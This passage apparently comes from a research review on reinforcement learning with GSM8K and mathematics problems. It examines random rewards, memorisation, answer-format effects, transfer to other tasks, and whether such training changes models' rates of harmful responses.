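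r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct value is 200 and the model answers 199.5, it loses 0.25 for the absolute error and about 0.001 for the relative error, so it earns about 0.75.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with GRPO on 700 expressions and tested on 300 others. With correct rewards, its performance improved steadily and eventually passed the best of 16 attempts it made before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, but it did not pass its best of 16 from before training.

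This result is good evidence that reward training can improve a skill without drawing on remembered answers, but weaker evidence that memory explains the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. Besides being uncontaminated, the new test has no word problems, uses a graded reward and requires long decimal answers. Random rewards might have failed there for any of these reasons.

### How a random reward can change a model

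Shao et al. and Wu et al. both point to GRPO's clipping as a reason that updates from random rewards may not cancel out, even though good and bad solutions are equally likely to get a positive advantage. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability past the clipping limits, but not the incentive to bring it back.

In the earlier example of a token that started at 0.50, this pull back works from both sides. For a token that started at 0.85, the same setting gives limits of 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the token never reaches the upper limit, and the only remaining pull is upwards. Tokens that the model already favours therefore become still more likely, whatever the reward, and whether they belong to a memorised answer or a sound habit of reasoning.

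In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorisation inside a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards. During training on incorrect rewards, the probability the model assigned to the MATH-500 answers kept rising, but the probability it assigned to the full text, including the questions, fell. Both probabilities fell for Llama and for OLMo, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI.

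The researchers then copied internal signals from the trained model into the original one, a layer at a time, and checked whether the original gave the trained model's correct answers. This worked well up to layer 20 and much less well from layer 21. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons in these layers, they could raise or lower the model's score on contaminated tests.

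The experiments are more convincing about where the change happens than about whether it is memory. The researchers treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a model can also improve because it formats its answers better or reasons more consistently. They also used Minerva as one of their two main contaminated sets, although Qwen showed almost no sign of having memorised it when tested with half-shown questions. Like the earlier work, this study did not use GSM8K.

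The strongest evidence that memory does not fully explain the higher scores comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained two saved copies of the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 and tested them on newly generated problems in the style of GSM8K. One copy came from the end of ordinary pretraining and the other from slightly later, after five billion tokens of more task-focused text. They trained both on the same solutions with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

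| Model that wrote the solutions | Model trained | Accuracy before, % | Average gain, points | Best final accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later copy could not have memorised answers to problems that did not yet exist. In another experiment, the researchers replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The accuracy of one OLMo-2 copy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they randomised the instruction too, its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction seems to have prompted an approach the model had already learned, which some of the random updates happened to strengthen.

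Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to measure what a model is ready to learn. A model's current score can be a poor guide to this. Two copies of OLMo that each solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before this training reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. This agrees with the evidence in the previous section that the result depends largely on the starting model.

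The highest figures, however, come from the best of many runs. The run that reached 80% belongs to a group whose average gain was only 4.5 points. Picking out that run requires an answer key, which is the information the random reward left out. A random reward is therefore useful as a control or a diagnostic test, but not as a dependable way to train a model.

### Starting scores and answer formats

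Part of the apparent gain from random rewards may exist only because a chat template lowered the model's score before training. Many developers wrap questions in such a template, a set of markers that separate the user's words from the model's, but a base model has had little or no training on these markers. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 50.6% of MATH-500 with the official template and 72.2% without it. The general base model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved 40.0% with the template and 67.6% without it. The template made almost no difference to the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 72.2% with it and 72.8% without.

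Training with random rewards raised the model's score by 21.4 points, from about 50% to roughly 72%. The untrained model scores about the same without the prompt template, so the random rewards may mostly have taught the model to handle the template. Correct rewards raised the score by about 8 points more than random rewards did.

Training can also raise a model's score without improving its reasoning, by teaching it to put answers in the format the grading program can read. Suppose a model solves 90% of GSM8K problems but formats only 85% of its answers correctly. If solving and formatting are independent, its measured score is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%. Training that taught the format perfectly and nothing else would raise the score to 90%.

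This could explain the two starting scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the 13-parameter experiment. Morris and colleagues took the 76% from their own GSM8K runs and the 88.2% from the SimpleRL-Zoo project. Alibaba's own technical report for Qwen2.5 gives 91.6%. The choice of starting score changes the result completely:

| Starting score | 13 numbers, reward (91%) | 120 numbers, reward (95%) | 13 numbers, imitation (83%) |
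|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | +15 | +19 | +7 |
| 88.2% | +2.8 | +6.8 | −5.2 |
| 91.6% | −0.6 | +3.4 | −8.6 |

Neither of the last two rows is a proper measurement, because the starting and final scores come from different set-ups, but they show how little of the 15-point gain is certain. The paper also reports that a GSM8K run took a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to 70%, an improvement of over 10 points. That model must have started below 60%, but the table lists it at 76.0%. So before training, both models seem to have scored well below what they could achieve because of the GSM8K set-up.

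The comparison between the two training methods is still valid despite this problem, because it doesn't depend on the starting score. But the problem casts doubt on the idea that 13 numbers can encode a large improvement in reasoning. They may encode little more than an instruction about how to present an answer.

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the figures in seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with developers' reports and standardised tests. They found that most of the papers had understated how well the models performed before training. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly tested. Carrino and colleagues may also have understated the starting score in their GRPO results. Their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 71.0% on GSM8K after training, below the 73.2% that Alibaba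 reports for the same model without further training.

Training is a reasonable way to teach a model to work with a particular prompt or answer format, which helps anyone who has to use it. A low starting score is therefore not always a mistake, but it is wrong to describe the resulting improvement as better reasoning.

### Errors in the answer key

Errors in the answer key matter most when scores are close to perfect, because even a perfect reasoner would lose marks to them. In 2025, researchers at MIT released GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the test set. They ran several leading models on all 1,319 problems and inspected the 219 on which at least one model's answer differed from the key. They removed 110 of these as ambiguous or otherwise faulty, corrected the answers to 10 and kept the other 99 unchanged, leaving 1,209 problems in the test set.

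Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 each made 45 errors on the original GSM8K test. On the corrected version, GSM8K-Platinum, Claude made 2 and Llama made 17. Almost all of Claude's apparent errors came from flaws in the original test, so a score of about 97% on it can mean nearly perfect performance.

Errors in the answer key can also help detect memorization. In the problem about Tina's soda, the right answer is 14 but the printed answer is 11. A model has little reason to answer 11 unless it has seen the key or happened to make the same mistake. A model that scored 99% or more on the original test would have to match many such errors, which would suggest that it had memorized answers.

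GSM8K-Platinum corrects only the test problems. The training set also contains errors, and when the answer key is wrong, the reward makes correct solutions less likely whenever another solution in the group happens to match the key. With an error rate of a few per cent this probably does little harm, but it is another reason to stop training before the model's answers match the whole key.

### Measuring the gain on new problems

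A sound test of reinforcement learning measures the model's accuracy on both GSM8K and a matched set of new problems, before and after training. The gap between the two scores after training is not enough on its own, because some of it may have existed before. Suppose a model goes from 60% to 75% on GSM8K and from 56% to 70% on the new problems. The final gap is 5 points, but 4 of them were there before training, and the model gained 14 points on the new problems compared with 15 on GSM8K.

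Researchers should give the untrained model the prompt that suits it best and enough tokens to finish its solutions. They should also report, before and after training, how many responses contained no readable answer. If that number falls sharply, they can have people extract the answers from a sample of responses, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM1k, to separate learning the format from learning to solve the problems.

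A run with random rewards shows how much improvement comes from the training procedure and the prompts alone. It needs to be repeated several times because the results vary so much between runs, and the average is more informative than the best run. Testing a second model family helps show whether the results are specific to Qwen.

Sets of this size limit the precision of even a careful comparison. If training changes the outcome on a quarter of the problems and the model attempts each problem once, the difference between the gains on GSM8K and GSM1k has a margin of error of about four points. An experiment could therefore confirm that most of a 15-point gain carries over to new problems, but it would provide very little evidence about whether a 3-point gain does.

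## Whether the gains carry over to harder mathematics and other tasks

Training that improves a model on new grade-school problems may still help little with other tasks. Transfer is a change in performance, for better or worse, on tasks outside the training data. Researchers have looked for it in competition mathematics, other languages, programming, puzzles and conversation. Only a few trained on GSM8K alone. The rest used harder and more varied mathematics, so their results are weaker evidence about the effects of training on GSM8K.

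### Harder mathematics after training on GSM8K alone

Zhao and colleagues trained five of their billion-parameter models on GSM8K with PPO and tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Each model's pretraining data had included different solved problems. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on a single attempt and by majority vote over 64 attempts.

| Solved problems in pretraining | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Majority of 64, before | Majority of 64, after |
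|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 12.2 |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 (four passes) | 8.6 | 12.6 | 22.6 | 26.0 |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4 | 43.6 | 46.2 | 52.8 |
| All three | 33.4 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 54.6 |
| OpenMathInstruct2, MMQA (another set of solved problems) | 34.6 | 44.4 | 51.2 | 55.0 |

All five models improved, although the reward training contained no competition problems. The three that had been trained on OpenMathInstruct2 gained about ten points each, and the other two gained four or five. Zhao and colleagues attribute the larger gains to earlier training on problems similar to those in the test, since both OpenMathInstruct collections include synthetic problems derived from MATH. That explanation fits the results for OpenMathInstruct2 but not for OpenMathInstruct1, because the model trained on four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 gained slightly less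 than the one whose only solved problems came from TinyGSM, which has no MATH-style problems.

The form of the solutions may matter too. OpenMathInstruct2 solutions end in a boxed answer, which can be a fraction or a formula, while a TinyGSM program returns a number.

The starting score also affects the size of the gain. If training doubles the odds of success on every problem, a solve rate of 50% rises to 67%, but a solve rate of 2% rises only to 4%. The TinyGSM model's overall odds of success rose the most, by a factor of 2.1, compared with about 1.5 for the other four. The ten-point gains therefore partly reflect how many problems the models could already solve some of the time. Before any reward training, the three models with OpenMathInstruct2 solved 80% to 83% of MATH-500 at least once in 64 attempts, so a rise from 33% to 44% in single attempts did not require a new ability.

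Training on MATH's own problems helped no more than training on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues trained the same three models with PPO on the MATH training set, and the models scored 39.2% to 42.8% on MATH-500, slightly below the scores in the table. The researchers kept the settings from the GSM8K runs, which may not have suited MATH, and differences of this size could be chance. Still, if easy problems help as much as hard ones, the models probably became more consistent at something both sets require, such as reading the question carefully or finishing the solution in a usable form, rather than learning more advanced mathematics.

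Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4.5 to classify the errors that each model made before training and corrected afterwards. Most were misreadings of the question or faulty algebra and logic, and relatively few were arithmetic slips. In one problem, the two-digit number "B6" is a perfect square, and the solver must count the possible values of B. The untrained model treated B itself as a two-digit number and found no solutions. The trained model wrote 10B + 6 = x² and found both values, 1 and 3. The researchers take the classification as a sign of better comprehension. But if most of a weak model's errors are misreadings, most of the errors it happens to correct will be too. A fairer analysis would also classify the errors on problems that the model solved before training but got wrong afterwards.

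With one attempt per problem, none of the models solved more than two of the 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, before or after training. On AIME problems going back to 1983, the scores of the three models pretrained on data that included OpenMathInstruct2 rose from under 3% to between 6.5% and 7.9%. Zhao and colleagues warn that the older AIME problems may overlap with MATH, the source of much of those models' pretraining data.

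The results for 64 attempts look better but are hard to trust. On the recent problems, pass@64 rose by 4 to 19 points. But the paper lists one of the untrained models at 0% in one table and 10% in another, so the starting scores are uncertain by about as much as the typical gain. Random guessing would solve about 6% of the problems in 64 attempts.

### Translated GSM8K and the language of reasoning

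*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports a wider set of GSM8K-only runs. The researchers used GPT-4o to translate the training problems into five languages, then trained three small instruction-tuned models on each translation with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. To track the language of the reasoning, they removed the formulas and measured what share of the remaining words were in the question's language.

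The table gives the gain in points on the translated GSM8K test. The brackets show the percentage of words in the question's language before and after training.

| Language | OLMo 2, 1B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +34.3 (76 → 0) | +7.4 (96 → 94) | +1.3 (92 → 93) |
| Japanese | +45.4 (86 → 2) | +6.6 (97 → 96) | +7.5 (97 → 96) |
| Korean | +39.9 (94 → 14) | +14.5 (91 → 82) | +3.5 (97 → 94) |
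| Thai | +27.2 (82 → 1) | +16.3 (94 → 84) | +31.7 (87 → 8) |
| Ukrainian | +37.8 (76 → 0) | +17.1 (83 → 0) | +4.9 (99 → 99) |

OLMo, which was trained mainly on English, switched to English in every run. Llama switched only in Ukrainian and Qwen only in Thai. The researchers call this cross-lingual collapse. In Llama's Ukrainian run, the switch happened between about steps 100 and 250 of training, and accuracy jumped over the same period.

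GRPO favours whichever kind of solution is right more often, which is also why Zhao and colleagues' models usually settled on a single solution format. Here the English solutions were right more often, and nothing in the reward favoured the language of the question. The researchers conclude that the models that switched to English improved by using their stronger English reasoning, not by becoming better at reasoning in the other language. This is good evidence that reward brings out existing abilities.

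The switch also affected transfer to harder mathematics. On translated MATH-500 problems, the eight Llama and Qwen runs that kept mostly to the question's language gained 1 to 7 points. The two that switched, Llama's Ukrainian run and Qwen's Thai run, gained 12 and 24 points. OLMo gained only 2 to 6 points despite switching every time, probably because a model of its size can solve few of these problems even in English.

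Harder training problems made a switch away from the question's language more likely. When Qwen trained on Korean GSM8K alone, 94% of its words on the GSM8K test were still Korean after 2,000 steps. When the researchers mixed in harder problems, the share fell to 14.5%. Accuracy on the Korean version of MATH-500 was 46.7% after the mixed training and 27.1% after GSM8K alone. An additional reward for staying in the question's language kept Llama from switching out of Ukrainian, but its accuracy then improved less.

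The language of the reasoning matters to users who want to check it but don't read English. The change in language also appeared on questions outside mathematics. On Korean general-knowledge questions, 72% of Qwen's words were Korean after training on GSM8K alone, and its accuracy was 31.5%. After the mixed training, 23% of its words were Korean and its accuracy was 33.4%. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it does not show whether training on GSM8K improved the answers.

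### A measure of transfer from broader mathematics

Most of the evidence on tasks further from arithmetic comes from training on mathematics problems other than GSM8K. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen3-14B on problems from MATH and from DeepScaleR, a collection of harder competition problems. They trained one version with GRPO, rewarding correct answers, and trained others to imitate correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model.

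Huan and colleagues measured transfer with an index. For each test, they calculated the relative gain,

(score after − score before) / score before

and averaged it within three groups of four tests: mathematics, other reasoning (programming, science, planning and medicine), and tasks that need little reasoning. The index for a group is

100 × average relative gain in the group / average relative gain in mathematics

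A positive index means the model improved on average on the tasks in the group. The reward-trained model scored +79.6 on other reasoning and +29.3 on tasks that need little reasoning. A model that imitated solutions with long reasoning scored +68.6 and −41.2 on the same two groups. The researchers also tested more than 20 published models, and those trained by reward consistently had higher indices than those trained by imitation.

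The index has a serious weakness, because a low starting score inflates the relative gain. On CoQA, which tests answering questions about a passage, the reward-trained model went from 10.0% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 182%. This accounts for 88% of the group's total gain, and without CoQA the index falls from 29 to about 5. In the other group, the score on ACPBench, a planning test, rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. This accounts for 87% of that group's gain, and without ACPBench the index would be about 15.

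A small gain in mathematics also inflates the index. One imitation-trained model improved so little in mathematics that its index for other reasoning was +741.5. The individual scores are much more informative than the index.

### The same starting model in another laboratory

In the mathematics runs described earlier, Cheng and colleagues trained the same Qwen base model on problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. They also trained Gemma-3-12B, which was already instruction-tuned. The table shows percentage scores before and after the reward training.

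| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
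| HEAD-QA (medicine) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Both Qwen runs improved in programming, science and planning, so practice in mathematics seems to have helped this model with other kinds of reasoning. Results differed on following instructions and spotting invented facts, where Cheng and colleagues found losses of nearly seven points. Huan and colleagues' run also improved much more on AIME, so the two trained models are not equivalent.

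The starting scores also differ, even though the untrained model was the same. On ACPBench they are 10.7% and 54.3%, which suggests that Huan and colleagues' very large gain in planning came mostly from the test set-up.

Gemma's scores fell on six of the eight tests outside mathematics, though most of the losses were small, and it gained little in mathematics. The kind of starting model may explain part of the contrast. A base model has had little practice in answering questions, so any training that rewards a clear, complete answer can help it on many tests. An instruction-tuned model such as Gemma has already learned to answer this way.

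Results for a smaller base model, Qwen3-4B, are similar. In *Where and What to Reward*, reward training on 5,000 mathematics prompts raised the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5% to 82.9%. Its score on Arena-Hard, which compares the quality of answers to open-ended requests, rose from 26.5 to 64.2. Its score on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge, stayed at 43.4%. The mathematics problems could hardly have taught the model to write better answers to open-ended requests, so they probably helped it make better use of what it had learned in pretraining.

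### How much imitation really destroys

Training a model to imitate mathematics solutions usually did more damage. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the model trained to imitate long reasoning fell from 69.2% to 42.3% on IFEval and from 35.7% to 2.3% on HaluEval. *Where and What to Reward* reports that a model's GPQA score fell from 43.4% to 10.1% after it was trained to imitate 5,000 solutions.

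Some of these scores are too low to be explained by lost knowledge alone. GPQA questions have four options and HaluEval questions have two, yes or no, so guessing would score about 25% and 50%. A model can only do much worse than this if it often fails to give an answer that the checking program accepts. Cheng and colleagues' imitation-trained models scored exactly 0% on HaluEval. Such a model would be just as unhelpful to a user, but a little more training on answer format might fix it, whereas lost knowledge would be harder to restore.

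Imitation sometimes works better than reward training. Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model reached 63.0% on AIME 2024 and 56.1% on GPQA-Diamond after imitating a larger Qwen model, compared with 33.1% and 47.3% after reward training. Gemma, which imitated the same solutions, got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, including those in programming, while Qwen got worse on ten. The researchers suggest that the teacher's way of writing was closer to what the Qwen model already did.

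Huan and colleagues compared their models' internal signals before and after training to find out why reward training does less harm. For mathematics, the average shift was 8.5 on their scale after reward training and 19.2 after imitation of long reasoning. But on tasks that need little reasoning, where imitation did the most damage, the shifts were nearly equal, at 36.9 after reward training and 38.2 after imitation, so this measure does not explain the difference in scores. The models' token probabilities are better evidence, since they moved much less under reward training on both kinds of task.

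### Better puzzles and worse code

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found a less favourable pattern. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 10,000 DeepScaleR problems, on 10,000 Countdown problems, or on both. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. The table gives scores in per cent. HumanEval and MBPP test programming, and the last two columns show results on logic puzzles.

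| Model and training | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Knights and Knaves | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, untrained | 56.4 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| Base, DeepScaleR | 76.0 | 82.0 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 21.5 |
| Base, Countdown | 67.2 | 23.8 | 35.4 | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| Base, both | 72.0 | 66.5 | 62.0 | 26.4 | 18.4 |
| Instruction-tuned, untrained | 69.0 | 82.9 | 62.8 | 10.1 | 31.5 |
| Instruction-tuned, DeepScaleR | 72.6 | 78.0 | 53.6 | 25.0 | 29.7 |
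| Instruction-tuned, Countdown | 72.4 | 79.9 | 61.2 | 24.3 | 29.4 |
| Instruction-tuned, both | 74.6 | 80.5 | 54.4 | 26.9 | 24.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that mathematics training helps with puzzles and hinders coding. The averages support this, but after DeepScaleR training, the base model gained 12 points on one programming test and lost 26 on the other. A real loss of programming skill should lower both scores. The researchers put three worked examples in the MBPP prompt and none in the HumanEval prompt, so the training may have changed how the model responded to the examples. They also report that scores can drop severely when the prompt templates used in training and testing differ.

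The gain on puzzles is uneven too. The base model improved on Zebra from a score of almost zero, which again suggests that it had not been answering in the required form. The instruction-tuned model, which could already do these puzzles, got slightly worse on them after every kind of mathematics training.

Training on Countdown did the most harm, cutting the base model's HumanEval score by 46 points. All Countdown problems have the same form, so the model can earn the reward with one fixed way of responding and carry it over to tasks where it does not work. Adding the more varied DeepScaleR problems restored most of the programming score. The instruction-tuned model lost only about three points on HumanEval after Countdown training, so instruction tuning seems to protect a model against this loss.

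Mathematics may not be the best source of general reasoning practice. In *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-4B scored 63.5% on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated reasoning problems, after reward training on 100 text-based games. It scored lower after reward training on mathematics or on code. Many Reasoning Gym problems resemble puzzles and games, so the result may partly reflect similarity between the training and the test.

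### An explanation based on strategies

Cheng and colleagues propose an explanation for why the same training helps on some tasks and hurts on others. They treat a response as two stages, in which the model chooses a strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification, and then carries it out. Reward training makes some strategies more likely on the training problems. This preference spreads to another task in proportion to how similar the model's internal representation of that task is to its representation of the training task.

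For a single training problem, their result takes this form:

new probability of a strategy ∝ old probability × (change on the training problem)^c

The change is the strategy's probability on the training problem after training, divided by its probability before. The exponent c measures the overlap between the new task and the training problem. With many training problems, their factors multiply.

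Suppose that training doubles how often a model reasons step by step on a mathematics problem, from 40% to 80% of its solutions, and cuts direct answers to a third, from 60% to 20%. On a new task, the untrained model reasons step by step 30% of the time.

| Overlap c | Step-by-step reasoning | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 49% |
| 1 | 72% | 28% |

The shift in the model's behaviour helps on new tasks that need careful reasoning but hurts on those that need a short, direct answer. On this account, imitating a teacher's solutions is riskier because it reinforces only the strategies in them, while the reward reinforces every strategy that leads to correct answers.

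The clearest support comes from a programming problem in which the model must sum the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The untrained Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs worked by sorting the numbers first. After reward training on mathematics and code together, all 1,024 attempts failed because the programs ran out of time. The model had apparently stopped using an efficient method that it used before training.

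The evidence for the theory is weaker for the losses it most has to explain. Cheng and colleagues classified strategies on six tests of mathematics, science and programming, and the mathematics-trained Qwen model improved on all six. They did not classify strategies on IFEval, HaluEval or ToolUse, where the model got worse.

Their individual examples from those tests do not clearly involve strategies. In a ToolUse task, the trained model made the right request to a tool but failed because it then invented further exchanges and repeated the request, which looks like a failure to stop. In a HaluEval task, it made what looks like a factual misjudgement by accepting the false claim that the magazine *First for Women* was founded before *Arthur's Magazine*, which dates from the 1840s.

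The account is also hard to refute. Cheng and colleagues did not measure the overlap c between real tasks, so they can explain any gain or loss afterwards but can't predict it. To test the account properly, researchers would need to estimate the overlap and the strategy changes from the training problems alone, then predict the direction of change on tasks they had not yet examined. The proofs also assume that the training problems don't overlap, which is unlikely to be true of any real training set, especially GSM8K.

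Some of the differences the theory is meant to explain are small enough to be due to chance. After mathematics training, the number of problems Qwen solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 27 to 25 on AIME 2024 and rose from 23 to 25 on AIME 2025. By the researchers' own test, a difference of two problems has a 0.5 probability of arising by chance.

### Which results apply to GSM8K

The finding most likely to hold for GSM8K is that reward training disturbs other abilities less than imitating another model's solutions does. It follows largely from the method, since training a model on its own solutions puts less pressure on it to change how it writes. The findings about answer formats should apply too. A model rewarded for ending every response with a number may do the same on a test that asks for a line of code or a yes-or-no answer.

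The gains in programming, science and planning do not extend so easily to training on GSM8K. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, Qwen wrote about 1.6 million solutions, each up to 16,384 tokens long, to varied competition problems. GSM8K problems take only a few sentences to solve, so the reward does little to encourage exploring several approaches or checking work, the habits most likely to help elsewhere. A model that already solves most of GSM8K would also learn little from it, so it would change little, for better or worse.

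Results on other training sets can't settle how severe GSM8K's side effects would be. The dataset is narrow, which could make them worse, as it did with Countdown, but it is also easy, which could make them milder, as in the Korean runs. GSM8K is far more varied than Countdown, so a collapse in programming as large as the one after Countdown training seems unlikely, particularly in an instruction-tuned model.

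There are few direct measurements outside mathematics. In the nanochat run described earlier, the score on school science questions fell by less than a point, which could easily be chance. The result gives no sign that practice on grade-school word problems improves reasoning in general, or that it does much harm.

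## Two views of what the training does to safety

GSM8K contains no harmful requests, and the reward depends only on the final number. If a model refuses fewer harmful requests after training on GSM8K, the change is a side effect. To check for this, researchers give the model the same harmful requests before and after training and have another model judge the responses. The harmful-response rate is the share of responses judged harmful.

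Some researchers think that reinforcement learning with a checkable reward leaves a model about as likely to refuse harmful requests as it was before. Others think that strengthening a model's reasoning weakens its refusals, even when the training data are harmless. The evidence for the first view comes mostly from reinforcement learning, and the evidence for the second comes mostly from imitation training. Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore about different kinds of training.

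### A theorem about safety and success

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, defend the first view with a theorem and a set of experiments. The theorem builds on the reweighting formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. For a given prompt, a response can follow many paths. Path r succeeds at the task with probability g(r) and is safe with probability s(r). Perfect training multiplies the probability of each path by

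w(r) = exp(g(r)/β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The safety rate after training is therefore the starting model's average of s × w, divided by its average of w. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

safety after − safety before = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where the covariance (Cov) and the average (E) refer to the starting model's responses. Cho and colleagues state this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof gives an exact equality. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and the safety rate stays the same.

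Suppose a model solves a programming task 40% of the time, and that 90% of its working programs are safe, compared with 99% of those that fail. Its overall safety rate is 95.4%. With β = 1, training makes working programs more common and the safety rate falls to 93.2%. With β close to zero, every program works and the rate falls to 90%.

Practically every solution to a GSM8K problem is harmless, whether right or wrong, so s is the same for every path and the covariance is zero. Responses to a harmful request earn no reward, so w is the same for every path and the covariance is again zero. The theorem predicts no change in either case.

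Like the reweighting formula, the theorem treats each prompt separately. If training on arithmetic weakens refusal, it must do so through the parameters that all prompts share, and the theorem does not cover such effects. The same reasoning would imply that imitation is safe, because a model that could adjust its response to each prompt separately would copy GSM8K solutions without changing its response to any harmful request. But Cho and colleagues measured large increases in harmful responses after imitation, so their theorem can't explain why the two methods differ.

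### The worst-case bound

For prompts on which safety and success are not independent, Cho and colleagues prove a second result:

|change in safety rate| ≤ √χ²

Here χ² measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. It is the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)², calculated for each path and averaged over the starting model's responses.

The bound is only useful if χ² is small, and a small β makes it large. Cho and colleagues used β = 0.0001 for their seven-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter one. At such values, the theoretical optimum puts almost all the probability on successful responses. If every path either succeeds or fails, and the starting model succeeds with probability p, the ratio of new to old probability approaches 1/p for successes and 0 for failures. Then

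χ² = p(1/p − 1)² + (1 − p) = 1/p − 1

and the bound approaches √(1/p − 1). A simpler argument gives a tighter limit. In this extreme case, training only replaces failures with successes, so the safety rate can't change by more than the share of failures, 1 − p.

| Solve rate before training | Worst-case bound, in percentage points | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23 | 5 |
| 80% | 50 | 20 |
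| 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 20% | 200 | 80 |

A safety rate can't change by more than 100 points, so the bound provides no information when the solve rate is 50% or less. It also applies only to the prompt in question, so a high solve rate on GSM8K gives no guarantee about harmful requests.

### The measured changes

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Cho and colleagues tested eight trained versions of Qwen2.5 models on 1,418 harmful requests from five collections, including 1,000 from BeaverTails. They added "Let's think step by step" to the start of each response and judged the results with a classifier from the HarmBench project. On average, the harmful-response rate fell by 3.2 percentage points after reward training and rose by 24.8 points after imitation.

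The averages conceal large differences between models. The table pools the five collections, counting every request equally.

| Trained model | Starting model | Method and subject | Rate before, % | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | reward, mathematics | 26.0 | +2.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | reward, mathematics | 59.8 | −8.8 |
| Cho and colleagues, 7B, REINFORCE++ | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | reward, mathematics | 59.8 | −20.4 |
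| CodeR1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | reward, programming | 14.5 | +0.6 |
| Cho and colleagues, 7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | reward, mathematics | 14.5 | +2.3 |
| Cho and colleagues, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | reward, mathematics | 9.8 | +4.0 |
| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | imitation, mathematics | 9.8 | +15.2 |
| s1.1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | imitation, mathematics | 9.8 | +34.3 |

After training, the rate of harmful responses rose in four of the six reward-trained models, by an average of 2.4 points. The average across all six fell only because of the two runs that began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had little safety to lose because it responded harmfully to 60% of the requests before training.

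The 20-point fall in the REINFORCE++ run may not reflect better refusals either. The model's average harmfulness score from a second judge, on a scale of 0 to 4, barely changed, from 2.78 before training to 2.69 afterwards. The HarmBench classifier does not count vague or very short responses as harmful, so its rate can fall because a model's answers have become less usable. Cho and colleagues list this run under a different starting model in their table of mathematics scores, though the published averages match the one shown here.

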